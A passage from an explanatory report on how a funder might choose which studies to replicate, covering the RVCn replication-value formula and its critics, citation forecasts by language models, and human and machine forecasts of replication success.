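Isager and colleagues nevertheless call this weak evidence. If the scores had come out equal, they could have blamed the researchers' choices instead of the formula. The difference they did find could mean that both the scores and the researchers' choices reflect something other than value, such as fame. The team counted citations in 2020, years after the replicators had made their choices, and a well-publicised replication may have brought the original more citations. They also had to drop 11,033 of the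 15,104 comparison studies they started with because article identifiers were missing. Many of the replicated studies came from a single large project with its own selection procedure. The analysis was exploratory, and the team was testing a formula it had invented.

Pittelkow and colleagues add that the test treats how researchers choose as evidence of how they should choose. If researchers already picked the most valuable targets, nobody would need a formula. Isager and colleagues reply that RVCn is meant to guide choices but is also a measurement, so it makes sense to check it against experts' choices. They concede that this was perhaps the least severe test the formula should have passed. Replicators usually say that they look for important and uncertain findings, so a score built from rough measures of importance and uncertainty was likely to favour the findings they chose. The result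 is some reassurance that the formula isn't absurd, but it gives a funder no reason to think that using the formula would lead to better choices than experts already make.

### A trial run in social neuroscience

In *Exploring a formal approach to selecting studies for replication*, Isager, Lakens and colleagues (2023) tried the first two steps on a whole research area and then read some of the papers closely. They chose studies of social behaviour that use fMRI, a type of brain scan, because replications in this area are rare and expensive. They searched a database for articles from 2009 to 2019, found 7,413, and kept the 2,268 that seemed feasible to replicate. From these they drew 1,500 at random and scored 1,358 studies.

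Citation counts were easy to collect, and the choice of database hardly mattered. The average yearly count up to 2019 predicted citations in 2020 fairly well, with a correlation of 0.75. Predictions were too low for recent papers in particular, because papers collect few citations in their first two years. B's score of 3.0 is therefore probably too low even before the extra year in the formula lowers it further.

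Sample sizes took more work because student assistants had to find each one by hand, which took a few minutes when the paper stated it clearly. When three people coded the same 250 studies, they agreed exactly on 77% of them. At five minutes each, 1,000 studies would take about 83 hours, which is still little work compared with a single fMRI replication.

The team had also hoped to collect better measures of uncertainty. In pilot studies, they could usually identify a paper's main claim from its abstract, but often couldn't tell which of its many statistical tests supported that claim. Without knowing the test, they couldn't calculate a standard error or a Bayes factor. Much of the argument for RVCn is that these more informative measures are often impossible to collect for a long list of papers.

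The ranking depended heavily on how the team measured impact. When they replaced citations with a score for attention in the news and on social media, only two studies stayed in the top ten. Adjusting citation counts for differences between fields also produced a very different top ten.

The team then checked 44 studies, mostly from the top and bottom of the rankings. About a quarter did not belong there or had errors in their entries. Eight had nothing to do with social neuroscience, one had not used fMRI, two were listed with the wrong sample size, and one was a single study entered as two. Other high scores were correct but misleading. Many top-ranked studies had few participants but measured each of them many times, which can give a precise result. One paper seemed to be cited mainly for its literature review. A study of how people navigate got a lot of attention because news reports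 claimed that satellite navigation turns off the brain. The study had not shown that, so replicating it would do little to correct the reports.

Isager and colleagues conclude that their attempt was unsuccessful. They recommend starting with a narrower set of studies that have similar designs, and having people who know the topic do the close reading. This is sensible, but it makes the formula less useful to a funder whose candidates come from many fields. The funder could rank candidates within each topic, but would have to use judgement to divide the budget between topics.

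### Criticisms and replies

In 2025, the journal *Meta-Psychology* published a set of commentaries on RVCn with a reply from its inventors.

Bomm, Peterson and Bakker (2025), in *Replication Value Usage and its Performance for Large Sample Sizes*, object that the formula barely separates studies with large samples, which are common in political science and economics. The term 1/√n is 0.045 for 500 participants and 0.018 for 3,000, so scores cluster near zero, and an editor might have to choose between studies based on a difference in the second decimal place. They propose replacing √n with log(n + 1). Isager and colleagues think this is sensible for fields where most samples are large, as long as a relatively small sample still counts as a reason to replicate.

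Scores near zero don't matter if only the order does, since a funder could multiply them all by 1,000 without changing it. The revision can change the order. With natural logarithms, A scores 8.7, C 6.6 and B 4.6, so C overtakes B. Bomm and colleagues wanted to stop citations from dominating the score, but the logarithm gives citations more influence by weakening the effect of sample size. Going from 500 participants to 3,000 lowers the original score by 59% and the revised score by only 22%. A better argument for the logarithm is that most of the doubt about a very large study comes from its design and measurements, and more participants don't reduce that doubt.

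Sample size can also be a poor guide to uncertainty. In *Valuing replication value*, Takashima and Yamada like the idea of supervisors using RVCn to find replication projects for students, but suggest measuring uncertainty another way. In vision science, for example, a study of a few people can be quite precise. RVCn's inventors agree, and say that users should compare only studies for which sample size indicates uncertainty about equally well.

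Critics also complain that citations measure only influence on scientists. If an education ministry buys reminders for every school, the reminder trial gains no citations. Bekkers (2025), in *Replication Value Increases With Transparency, Test Severity, and Societal Impact*, would give priority to claims that affect many lives or large sums of money, especially where current policies are failing. In another commentary, Beerdsen proposes that for research used in court, a reference in a legal document should count the same as a journal citation. Isager and colleagues accept both points and think Beerdsen's weighting may be too low. A funder that mainly wants to improve policy should therefore replace the citation count rather than correct for it later, because otherwise a finding with much practical use and few citations may never reach the shortlist.

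Bekkers also wants to replace sample size with the severity of the original test, meaning how likely the claim was to fail the test if it was false. A small sample can be reasonable if researchers had grounds to expect a large effect, and a large study can be a weak test if the researchers tried many analyses and reported the best one. On this view, the best targets are important claims that have been tested only weakly and that a replication could test more severely. Bekkers adds that the original study should be documented well enough to repeat. The inventors reply that reviewers can consider all this during the close reading and should overrule the ranking where necessary.

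Severity is a better measure of doubt than sample size, but judging it requires reading the paper, and the fMRI team often couldn't find the main test. Leaving severity until the third step therefore makes sense, but a large, badly designed study will rarely get that far. Rainey (2025), in *Use and Misuse of a Fast Approximation*, points out that a large sample may not be large for its purpose, because measuring how an effect differs between groups takes far more people than measuring the effect itself. A funder could reduce the problem by letting specialists add findings with known flaws to the shortlist, whatever their scores.

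Pittelkow and colleagues complain that the formula leaves out feasibility, which researchers who run replications rate as very important. A study is feasible to replicate only if the replicators have the money, time, staff and skills. The inventors answer that replicators should exclude impossible targets in the first step and weigh practical matters again in the third and fourth. This answer seems adequate, because feasibility depends on who does the replication. The same brain-scanning study might be easy for a hospital and impossible for a psychology department, so a single published score could not include feasibility. Pittelkow and colleagues now prefer a checklist that replicators can use to explain their choices. The inventors also consider checklists useful, but note that a formula has the added benefit of making the choice faster.

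The most damaging criticisms concern bias in citations. Fillon and Chandrashekar (2025), in *The Replication Dilemma*, describe services that sell citations and journals that inflate their own counts. Some journals have added references to a paper's database record that don't appear in the paper. Well-known authors attract citations because of their status, so replicators who follow the formula would keep choosing the same few people's work. Fillon and Chandrashekar want to screen out unreliable journals and suspicious citation patterns before calculating scores. The formula's inventors say reviewers can remove such cases during the close reading.

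Either approach can remove a paper with too many citations, but neither can restore one excluded for having too few. Rainey notes that a neglected paper may need replication more than a famous one, because few studies have tested anything similar, while the famous paper may have plenty of indirect support. If the funder reads only the 50 highest-scoring papers out of 1,000, it won't find out what it missed among the other 950.

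Bekkers raises a different bias, citing a 2021 study by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy that found that papers that fail to replicate are cited more than papers that replicate. He warns that choosing by citations would therefore produce replication failures for years to come. That would be fine for a funder that wants to correct influential mistakes, as long as nobody takes the resulting failure rate as the rate for the whole field. But the replications would be wasted if experts already know that the findings are false. Isager and colleagues acknowledge that the formula would overestimate what a replication could add in that case.

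Rainey worries most that busy people will skip the close reading and treat a low score as a reason for rejection, the misuse that Feldman warned about. Isager and colleagues agree that this would be a misuse, but they think the score can sometimes be used on its own. A journal could promise to publish replications of any of its own papers that score above a set value, so replicators would know before starting that their work would be published. Such a promise does little harm if the journal still considers replications of lower-scoring papers on their merits. The journal would have to specify the citation database and the date of the count, because a paper's score changes every year.

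## Estimating a finding's influence before it has citations

RVCn can't rank preprint D until researchers cite it, and by then many of them will have made the decisions that a replication could have improved. IFP estimates that a biomedical paper receives about 2.5% of its total citations in its first year, 7.5% in its second, and roughly 12% in each of the next three. If the funder waits three years for a citation record and the replication takes two more, the result will arrive after about 46% of the citations. If the replication starts now, the result will arrive after only about 10%. Even highly cited studies aren't reliably replicated later. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found an eligible replication for only 24 of 89 such studies.

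Even a rough forecast helps, because influence is so unequal. IFP estimates that the median paper in medicine or biology gets about 50 citations over 15 years, while a paper at the 99th percentile gets more than 1,300. In psychology, nearly 40% of articles get five or fewer citations in their first three years, according to *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*. Just setting aside the papers that few people will use would save a funder a lot of reading.

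### Citation curves and networks of papers

The oldest forecasts extend a paper's early citation curve. A 2013 model by Wang, Song and Barabási gives each paper a "fitness", which attracts citations, and a rate at which its appeal fades. Later models added other data but still needed some citation history. One for biomedical papers, described in *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026), used citations from the first two years. Such methods suit papers that are a few years old but can't help with D. Where the data exist, Isager and colleagues recommend them over a simple average of citations per year.

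Network models use links that exist on the day of publication, such as links to a paper's authors, its journal and the papers it cites. In *LLM4Impact*, Cao, Flicke and colleagues (2026) compared three of these models with newer methods. They drew 2 million papers from 2005 to 2020, trained the models on papers published up to 2017, and tested them on 500,000 later ones. To keep later citations out of the network, they reset every citation count to its value when the paper appeared. With the best network model, a typical error was to forecast 50 citations after five years for a paper that actually had about 17 or 140. Cao and colleagues' own system, which adds a language model that reads the title and abstract, narrows this to about 20 or 120. Retraining it without the language model raised the error on later papers by 13%, while leaving out the network raised it by only 4%.

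### Forecasts from the text

Li and Jacobson's system, MIRAI, forecasts a paper's citations using only its title, abstract and publication date. A language model turns the text into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a small neural network learns from older papers how those numbers relate to citations over the next one to five years. For papers posted to arXiv in early 2021, the rank correlation between forecast and actual five-year citations was 0.62, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship. A correlation of that size implies that the forecasts put roughly 72% of randomly chosen pairs of papers in the right order.

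Asking a general-purpose chatbot works much less well. Li and Jacobson had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, estimate the impact of 62,555 papers from early 2024, and compared the estimates with two years of citations. The 5% of papers that GPT-4o ranked highest received 23% of all citations, while MIRAI's top 5% received 37%. GPT-4o is now an old model, so this result is stronger evidence that training on citation records helps than that today's chatbots would do poorly.

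In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) forecast how many citations about 53,000 AI papers from October 2024 to September 2025 would receive in their first 12 months. The papers' text predicted citations better than facts about their authors and references, such as how often other papers had cited them. The best forecasts came from an AI agent that spent up to 12 hours designing and testing its own method. These forecasts were still off by 4.3 citations on average, when the average paper received 5.8.

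Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a language model called Scientific Judge to pick the more-cited of two papers from the same field and period. It was right for 83% of 904 pairs from 2025, up from 72% before training. They used only pairs with a clear gap in citations, which are easier to order, so the result may not mean that Scientific Judge is better than MIRAI, which was right for 72% of pairs. The 2025 papers had also had little time to collect citations, so the test measured early attention.

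| Test | Information used | Papers | Outcome | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Jacobson, MIRAI | Title, abstract, date | arXiv, early 2021 | Five-year citations | Rank correlation 0.62 |
| Li and Jacobson, MIRAI | Title, abstract, date | arXiv, early 2024 | Two-year citations | Rank correlation 0.58 |
| Li and Jacobson, GPT-4o | Title, abstract | arXiv, early 2024 | Two-year citations | Rank correlation 0.34 |
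| Ajith and colleagues | Author and reference records | AI, 2024–25 | 12-month citations | Rank correlation 0.37 |
| Ajith and colleagues | Title, abstract | AI, 2024–25 | 12-month citations | Rank correlation 0.46 |
| Ajith and colleagues, AI agent | All of these | AI, 2024–25 | 12-month citations | Rank correlation 0.53 |
| Tong and colleagues | Two titles and abstracts | arXiv, 2025 | Which has more citations | 83% of pairs |

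Citation counts are harder to predict over shorter periods because early counts depend more on luck. This may explain part of the gap between 0.62 for five years and 0.53 for one year.

*ForeCite* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.83 for models that forecast a paper's average monthly citations from its full text. Those models relied heavily on the title and abstract, so reading the rest of the paper may add little. The figure also comes from different papers and a different target. A funder should trust it as a forecast only if every training paper was older than every test paper.

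### Expert judgement

IFP thinks scientists' judgments of which findings will shape future research can be more accurate than citations, though it gives no accuracy figure. A specialist can notice, for example, that three laboratories are waiting for a result, which would not appear in any abstract.

General ratings of importance may be unreliable. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, review evidence that expert reviewers often disagree. In one experiment, researchers resubmitted 12 psychology articles under new author names to journals that had already accepted them, and most were rejected. At a leading machine-learning conference, two panels judged the same submissions, and an estimated 60% of decisions looked arbitrary, compared with 78% if the panels had chosen at random. These reviewers were judging quality, not forecasting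 influence, but there is little reason to expect them to agree more about influence. A funder would do better to ask experts what they themselves plan to do with a finding, which only they know.

### Why the tests may flatter the forecasts

A language model asked to forecast a paper's influence may already have been trained on text about the paper's success. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) found that how much models recall of a paper correlates with its citations. This held even for 2024 papers that had almost no citations when the models were trained, probably because the training data included blog posts, news and other early discussion. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling a model to ignore information from after the forecast date doesn't work, because it can't reliably identify which information is too recent. *OracleProto* (2026) adds that a model's stated cutoff date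 doesn't guarantee that it has no later information.

This casts some doubt on the best results. Cao and colleagues tested on papers from 2018 to 2020 but used a language model released in 2024. They argue that memory can't be the explanation because untrained models forecast badly. But an untrained model could hold information about a paper's later fame and only learn to use it in forecasts through training. MIRAI's text encoder is also newer than the 2021 papers. The most convincing check is by Tong and colleagues, who repeated their comparison using only papers published after the release of the model they had started from. The gains from training remained. A funder can run a simpler test by storing its forecasts for this month's preprints and comparing them with citations a year later.

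Forecasts also reflect prestige and differences between fields. When Cao and colleagues changed one fact at a time for 20 computer science papers, changing the journal or conference moved the predictions most, while changing the authors mattered much less. A preprint usually has no journal yet, so a forecaster that relies on the journal will probably do worse on preprints than its published accuracy suggests. Prestige can't fully explain the forecasts, though, because Scientific Judge still improved with training on pairs of papers linked to the same academic. MIRAI's accuracy fell for papers from 2020 onwards as computer science made up a growing share of arXiv, and the decline came from physics and mathematics. MIRAI forecasts raw citations, so a funder covering several fields should compare papers only within each field.

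Authors could learn to write papers that the forecaster scores highly. Li and Jacobson had a language model propose 32 research ideas at a time and kept the one MIRAI scored highest. Another model judged the winners more significant than ideas produced without selection, but no more novel or technically sound. Li and Jacobson stopped at 32 because, with more candidates, an idea might win on superficial features of the text. Tong and colleagues trained a model to write ideas that Scientific Judge would rate highly. Anyone who produces papers with AI could optimize their abstracts the same way, so a funder should keep its forecaster private.

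Another problem is that publishing the forecasts can change which papers get cited. If a search engine shows highly rated papers first, more people will read and cite them, and the forecasts will look accurate partly because they were public. The extra influence is real, so those papers may still be worth replicating. But papers with low forecasts lose readers as well as any chance of being replicated.

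Some papers go unnoticed for years before researchers start using them, and Isager and colleagues warn that even a full citation history may not reveal them. Such papers seem to be rare, as *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that very few articles become highly cited after the first few years. The funder can catch some of them by repeating its forecasts each year, because a replication done when interest picks up will still come before most of the use.

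### Do findings that fail attract more citations?

If unreliable findings were also the most cited, choosing findings by forecast citations would find failures without a separate estimate of how doubtful each finding is. Bekkers based the warning about citation-based selection on *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021), which covers 80 papers from three large replication projects in psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence for more interesting results, but they did not test this.

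Later evidence makes a link between citations and replication success look doubtful. Dougherty and Horne examined 190 replications, 80 of them successful, and found that citations did not predict which ones succeeded. The data favoured no relationship by about 13 to 1. Papers in journals with higher impact factors (average citations per article) seemed somewhat less likely to replicate, but that evidence was inconclusive.

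The two analyses may differ because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy compared average citation counts, which a few highly cited papers can dominate, while Dougherty and Horne used logarithms, which reduce the weight of those papers. The gap in the 2021 study was also largest for *Nature* and *Science*, and the later sample came mostly from psychology journals. A funder should therefore estimate a finding's chance of failing separately, and not treat a high citation forecast as evidence for or against the finding.

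Papers also continue to be cited after their findings fail to replicate, so many citations appear not to depend on whether the finding is true. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in the citation gap between papers that failed to replicate and those that replicated after the failures became public, and only 12% of the later citations they checked mentioned the failure. Clark, Connor and Isch followed 228 papers for longer in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) and estimated that citations declined by an average of 14% over 14 years.

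### Counting what depends on a finding

A more direct measure of influence is how much planned work would change if the finding were false. IFP cites a survey that asked researchers how much each reference had affected their own study. For a paper with 50 citations, about 2% of the citing papers owed their whole project to it, and another 7.5% owed it a core part. IFP assumes that a false finding would change 85% of a study in the first group and 25% of a study in the second. The total change would then be 50 × (0.02 × 0.85 + 0.075 × 0.25), or about 1.8 studies' worth of work.

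Software can roughly estimate this count from published papers. Ajith and colleagues' dataset labels the references that are especially central to each paper, typically only two or three. But these labels exist only after someone has published a paper that uses the finding, and they don't cover its use in clinics, schools or companies.

For a new preprint, the funder has to look for plans. Suppose D, with its 10,000 participants, reports that texting parents about missing homework raises mathematics scores. A member of staff could collect the count in a few days:

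1. Write the finding as one sentence, so that everyone is asked about the same claim.
2. Search trial registries, study preregistrations and lists of new grants for work on texting parents, and check which guidelines are due for revision.
3. Search code and data repositories for software that has built in the finding, or datasets that assume it.
4. Write to the teams this turns up, to a few specialists and to likely buyers. Ask what they will decide in the next two years and what they would do differently if the finding were false.

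Most week-old preprints will not appear in any registry, so the letters matter most. Suppose the replies show two funded trials built around the finding, a third with a 20% chance of being funded, and four studies that would use the finding for a core part of their design.

| Planned research | Expected number | Share that would change | Studies' worth of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials built around the finding | 2.2 | 85% | 1.9 |
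| Studies using it for a core part | 4 | 25% | 1.0 |
| Studies mentioning it in passing | 12 | 0% | 0 |

The total is about 2.9, so more research already depends on D than on a median biomedical paper over 15 years, for which IFP's figures imply 1.8. The shares are IFP's assumptions, and the funder should replace them with the teams' own answers where it can.

The replies might also mention a school district about to buy the service for 40,000 pupils and a company making parent messages the default in its homework app. A total that combined these with the studies would mean little, so the funder can instead value the district's purchase the way the ministry valued its own, and ask the company how many families the default would reach. A dataset that assumes the finding is true can pass an error to every study that uses it, so the funder should count those studies too, but only once each,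 even if some also rely on D directly.

A funder with 1,000 preprints couldn't send letters for all of them, but could use a text forecast to choose 50. If MIRAI's result for early 2024 held here, those 50 would receive only about 37% of the citations to all 1,000, so the funder should also accept preprints found through registry searches or nominated by schools or clinics.

People who want a finding checked have a reason to exaggerate their plans, and an AI system can draft a hundred study proposals in an afternoon. The funder should give full weight only to plans that someone has paid for, such as a funded trial or a signed contract.

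## Estimating how likely a finding is to fail

The funder has learned from the replies to its letters roughly how much work depends on preprint D, but it still has to judge how likely D is to be wrong. RVCn uses sample size as a rough guide to how doubtful a finding is. A funder can also ask people or software to forecast whether a replication would succeed.

### Three meanings of uncertainty

A finding can be uncertain because its estimate is imprecise. The reminder trial estimated a gain of 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 6.8. A school could be confident that reminders help and still not know whether they help enough to be worth buying.

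People also call a finding uncertain when they mean it is probably false. Suppose a small trial reports that printing exams in blue ink raises scores by 20 points, and teachers give this a 3% chance of being true. A replication would almost certainly fail, but hardly anyone is unsure whether the claim is true. On Isager and colleagues' illustrative 0-to-1 scale, its uncertainty is only 0.06.

Finally, experts may disagree. If half of them think a finding is 90% likely to be true and the other half think 10%, the average is 50%, the same as if everyone had no idea. But each camp may know something the other doesn't, so it makes sense to have them compare reasons before anyone pays for new data. If they still disagree, a replication with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate would substantially change one camp's estimate whether it succeeded or failed. A failure would lower the believers'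 estimate from 90% to 49%, and a success would raise the sceptics' from 10% to 67%.

A high chance of failure is therefore a poor reason on its own to replicate a finding, as with the education ministry's finding that was 3% likely to be true. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) puts the expected benefit of replication lowest for findings that are extremely unlikely to be true or rest on debunked methods. Replicating findings nobody doubts also has little benefit. Isager and colleagues give the example of the Stroop effect (people are slow to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour), which hundreds of psychology classes replicate every year.

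An exception is when the people who disbelieve a finding are not the people using it. If researchers dismiss the blue-ink claim but 500 schools have switched to blue ink, a failed replication might change what the schools do. It would be cheaper to tell the schools what researchers think first, and to pay for the replication only if that doesn't persuade them.

The probability that a replication will succeed also differs from the probability that the finding is true. The ministry's finding was 60% likely to be true, and a replication with 90% power had a 56% chance of success (54% from a true finding and 2% from a false one). With 65% power, that chance would have been 41%, so forecasters need to know how large the replication will be. To get the probability that the finding is true from their forecast, the funder can subtract the false-positive rate and divide by the difference between power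 and the false-positive rate: (0.56 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.60.

### Forecasts by people

SCORE had two teams collecting forecasts from people. One, repliCATS at the University of Melbourne, uses small discussion groups. Each member reads the paper and privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate of the chance that the claim will replicate, with reasons. The members then see one another's answers, discuss them, and privately revise their own. A formula combines the revised estimates. *repliCATS-SCORE*, which describes the data, reports that the team did this for 4,000 claims and tried 38 ways of combining the answers.

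The other team, Replication Markets, ran surveys and prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out only if the replication succeeds. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 70 cents, traders put the chance of success at about 70%, and anyone who thinks the true figure is 50% can expect to profit by selling.

Prediction markets are hard to use for choosing which findings to replicate, because a bet can't be settled if the replication never happens. If traders know that the funder will replicate only the lowest-priced findings, they have little reason to bet on the rest. To address this, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues gave every study some chance of selection in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They had 162 social scientists trade on 41 online experiments, knowing that the team would replicate the 12 with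 the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 picked at random from the other 17. Payouts were larger on the random picks to offset their small chance of selection. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with 4 of the bottom 12. This is encouraging, but the groups were so small that the underlying replication rate could be anywhere from 52% to 98% for the top group and from 10% to 65% for the bottom group.

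The Center for Open Science reported that people's forecasts for SCORE were right 76% of the time with Replication Markets and 78% with repliCATS. Those figures are from each method's best measure, and the medians were 73% and 68%, respectively. The test used only 37 replications, so the 73% has a confidence interval from about 56% to 86%. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

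Accuracy can also mislead when most findings fail to replicate. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) points out that if only 25% of social psychology findings replicate, someone who always bets on failure will be right 75% of the time without knowing anything about the studies. A better test is whether a method gives a higher forecast to a claim that replicated than to one that failed. Both SCORE methods did so for about 76% of such pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

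Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, got weaker results. Their forecasters could read the original articles and the replication plans for 28 well-known experiments in social psychology and decision making. The market and the survey before it were each right about 18 of the 28, while predicting that every finding would replicate would have been right about 16. Outcomes had a correlation of 0.43 with market prices and 0.26 with survey answers, and with so few findings, the survey correlation could be due to chance. Forecasters were also too optimistic. Market prices implied that 70% of the findings would replicate, but 57% did. Four earlier projects, covering 103 findings, had found higher correlations (0.58 for markets and 0.56 for surveys) and similar optimism.

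Those earlier projects also support a much quicker forecast that uses only the original p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. Chandrashekar and colleagues report that 74% of findings with a p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of significant findings with higher p-values. This forecast is somewhat less accurate than a market or survey, but it takes a minute per paper. It is also crude, because the reminder trial, with a p-value of about 0.0047, would have fallen in the other group if its gain had been very slightly smaller.

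A funder with 1,000 candidates could apply the p-value rule to all of them and ask discussion groups about a shortlist of 50. The surveys seem good enough that a market is probably not worth the extra trouble. However, people in these studies took the surveys just before the markets opened, and they may have answered more carefully because they were about to bet.

### Forecasts by machines

The human forecasts took a lot of people's time, and SCORE also funded three automated systems that might have replaced them. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that none could distinguish claims that would replicate from those that wouldn't. The teams had few replication outcomes to learn from, so they designed the systems to predict experts' judgements instead. The systems matched the general spread of those judgements modestly well,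 which is little help in choosing between two claims. A review on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, describes a similar problem in an experiment where software traders priced all 30 test claims between about 0.62 and 0.76, predicting success for every one.

These failures were surprising after more promising work such as Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues' *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019), which trained models on four large replication projects. One possible reason is that a model can do well on the kind of studies it was trained on but badly on a broader mix. But SCORE began in 2019, so its systems are a poor guide to what newer language models can do.

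In the Center for Open Science's public *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), teams could use any automated method to predict whether new claims would replicate. They received the outcomes of earlier replications to learn from, along with details of the paper behind each new claim and, where available, the effect size and p-value. The first round used SCORE outcomes that were not yet public, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data.

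The Challenge uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the claim replicates and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Someone who knows nothing can score 0.25 by forecasting 50% every time.

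| Round | Claims scored | Teams | Teams that beat 0.25 | Share of claims that replicated | Top-rated fifth vs bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 10 | 0 | 52% | 4 points apart |
| 2 | 130 | 15 | 15 | 55% | 78% vs 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 15 | 8 | 46% | 61% vs 29% |

In round 1, every team's forecasts scored better than random numbers but worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The forecasts contained almost no information, since claims replicated about half the time whether the forecasts were confident or not.

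The teams then received the first round's outcomes to learn from, and in round 2 every team's best entry beat the 0.25 baseline, according to the centre's results. Teams could enter several sets of forecasts in a round, so counting only the best makes them look a little better than a funder should expect from a model it has to pick in advance. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports that "nearly all" models beat the baseline in round 2 and that the median model ordered 66% of success–failure pairs correctly, up from 53% in round 1. That is still below the 76% that people managed on SCORE claims, though the sets of claims differed.

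Round 3 was a harder test because the claims came from a different project, on health behaviour. According to the Center for Open Science, the models distinguished claims that replicated from those that didn't almost as well as in round 2. But their predictions were overconfident, especially for the claims they rated highest. The centre suspects that teams had grown used to a replication rate about ten percentage points higher than round 3's. It also warns against drawing strong conclusions from 41 claims. In August 2026 it promised a fuller analysis for the autumn, but none had appeared by early December.

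After round 2, the Center for Open Science wrote that automated prediction would need to score below 0.20 consistently to be a workable way of assessing research. The human market in the 28-study project scored 0.22. How far below 0.25 anyone could get is unclear, because the outcomes partly depend on chance. At SCORE's median sample size, a replication of a real but small effect, such as a true correlation of 0.10, has a 65% chance of reaching significance. A forecaster who knew this probability would predict 65% and still score about 0.23 on average. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) finds that at typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to tell whether the replication succeeded. Larger replications would improve forecasters' scores without any change in their methods.

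### Choosing targets with a forecast

Suppose a funder wants to find as many failures as it can with 20 replications. In round 2, 45% of all claims failed, compared with 67% of the bottom-rated fifth. Choosing at random would find about 9 failures, and choosing from the bottom fifth would find about 13, or 1.5 times as many. With the round 3 figures, the ratio falls to about 1.3, and the round 1 models would have given almost no advantage.

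A funder that wants to improve decisions should use the forecasts differently. Suppose the education ministry stood to gain $10 million or lose $8 million, as before, with findings from each group, and could run the same replication.

| Round 2 group | Chance of replicating | Implied chance of being true | Value of the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom fifth | 33% | 33% | $2.70m |
| All claims | 55% | 59% | $2.54m |
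| Top fifth | 78% | 86% | $0.21m |

Replicating a finding from the bottom fifth, those forecast least likely to replicate, is worth hardly more than replicating one picked at random. The ministry would not buy on the basis of such a finding without a replication, so the replication is useful only if it succeeds. Forecasting helps mostly by letting the funder skip the top fifth, where a replication is worth less than a tenth as much. The balance would shift with other stakes, but a funder with forecasts this rough would do well to use them to remove safe findings from the list, then choose among the rest by importance and cost.

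That only works if the forecasts can be trusted at the top, which is where the round 3 models were most overconfident.

### Forecasts in an unfamiliar field

Forecasts for a new field can rank findings in the wrong order or give probabilities that are too high or too low overall, and only the second error is easy to correct. In round 3 the ranking held up but the probabilities were too high. A funder that knows the new field's replication rate can correct for this using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Overall odds fell from 55/45 in round 2 to 46/54 in round 3, so the new odds were 0.70 times the old. A forecast of 70% has odds of 2.33, and multiplying by 0.70 gives 1.63, or 62%. This assumes that the move to a new field changes the odds of all claims by about the same factor. The funder would also have to replicate some randomly chosen findings to learn the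 new rate.

Forecasts in the study of COVID-19 preprints had the opposite problem. People used the repliCATS method to judge 100 claims from early pandemic research, and SCORE teams ran 29 adequately powered replications. About 65% succeeded, almost exactly what the more experienced forecasters had predicted on average. But the correlation between forecasts and individual outcomes was only 0.25 for these forecasters and 0.18 for a group of undergraduates, neither clearly different from zero. The forecasters knew roughly how many claims would replicate but had little idea which, and adjusting their probabilities would not fix that.

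Expertise didn't help much either. The study found no significant difference in average accuracy between the undergraduates and the experienced group, who were mostly doctoral students and early-career researchers. It also describes an earlier test in which specialists, who averaged about 90 papers each, forecast replications of five mouse experiments in cancer research. None of the five replicated, and the specialists' forecasts of whether the results would be significant were right only 30% of the time. A funder entering a new field should check forecasts against a few replications there before using them to exclude findings.

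### Authors who write for the forecaster

*The Language of (Non)replicable Social Science* (Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues) studied 299 replications and found that a paper's wording helped predict whether it would replicate, even after accounting for the study's design, results and authors. As with citation forecasts, authors could game this prediction, for example by having a language model rewrite a weak study in the style of a strong one to avoid a check.

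The same pressure applies to p-values. If replicators skip findings with p-values below 0.005, a researcher with a p-value of 0.02 has a reason to try other analyses until one falls below that threshold. The 74% replication rate comes from papers written without such a rule, so it would probably fall if the rule were adopted.

A funder can make this harder by having its own staff restate each claim in a plain sentence and giving forecasters only that and the study's design. It can also ask for a forecast based on the plan that researchers registered before collecting data. A contest run by the nonprofit Agency Fund, *Forecast the results of social science RCTs*, will test how well software can forecast the results of randomised trials from such plans. Its first round opens in December 2026. The organisers warn that models trained on published papers reflect journals' preference for positive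 results, so their forecasts may be too high. Still, if forecasters who see the plan for the blue-ink trial expect a gain of at most 1 point and the paper reports 20, the funder has a reason to doubt the result, and the researchers can't remove it by rewriting the abstract.

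## Dividing money between replication and new research

A funder that pays for replications has less to spend on new studies, so it has to decide how much of its budget to spend on each. At his confirmation hearing for US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. suggested that at least 20% of the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) should go to replication. IFP later estimated, in October 2025, that the NIH could usefully spend about 1.4% of its budget on replication.

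### IFP's calculation

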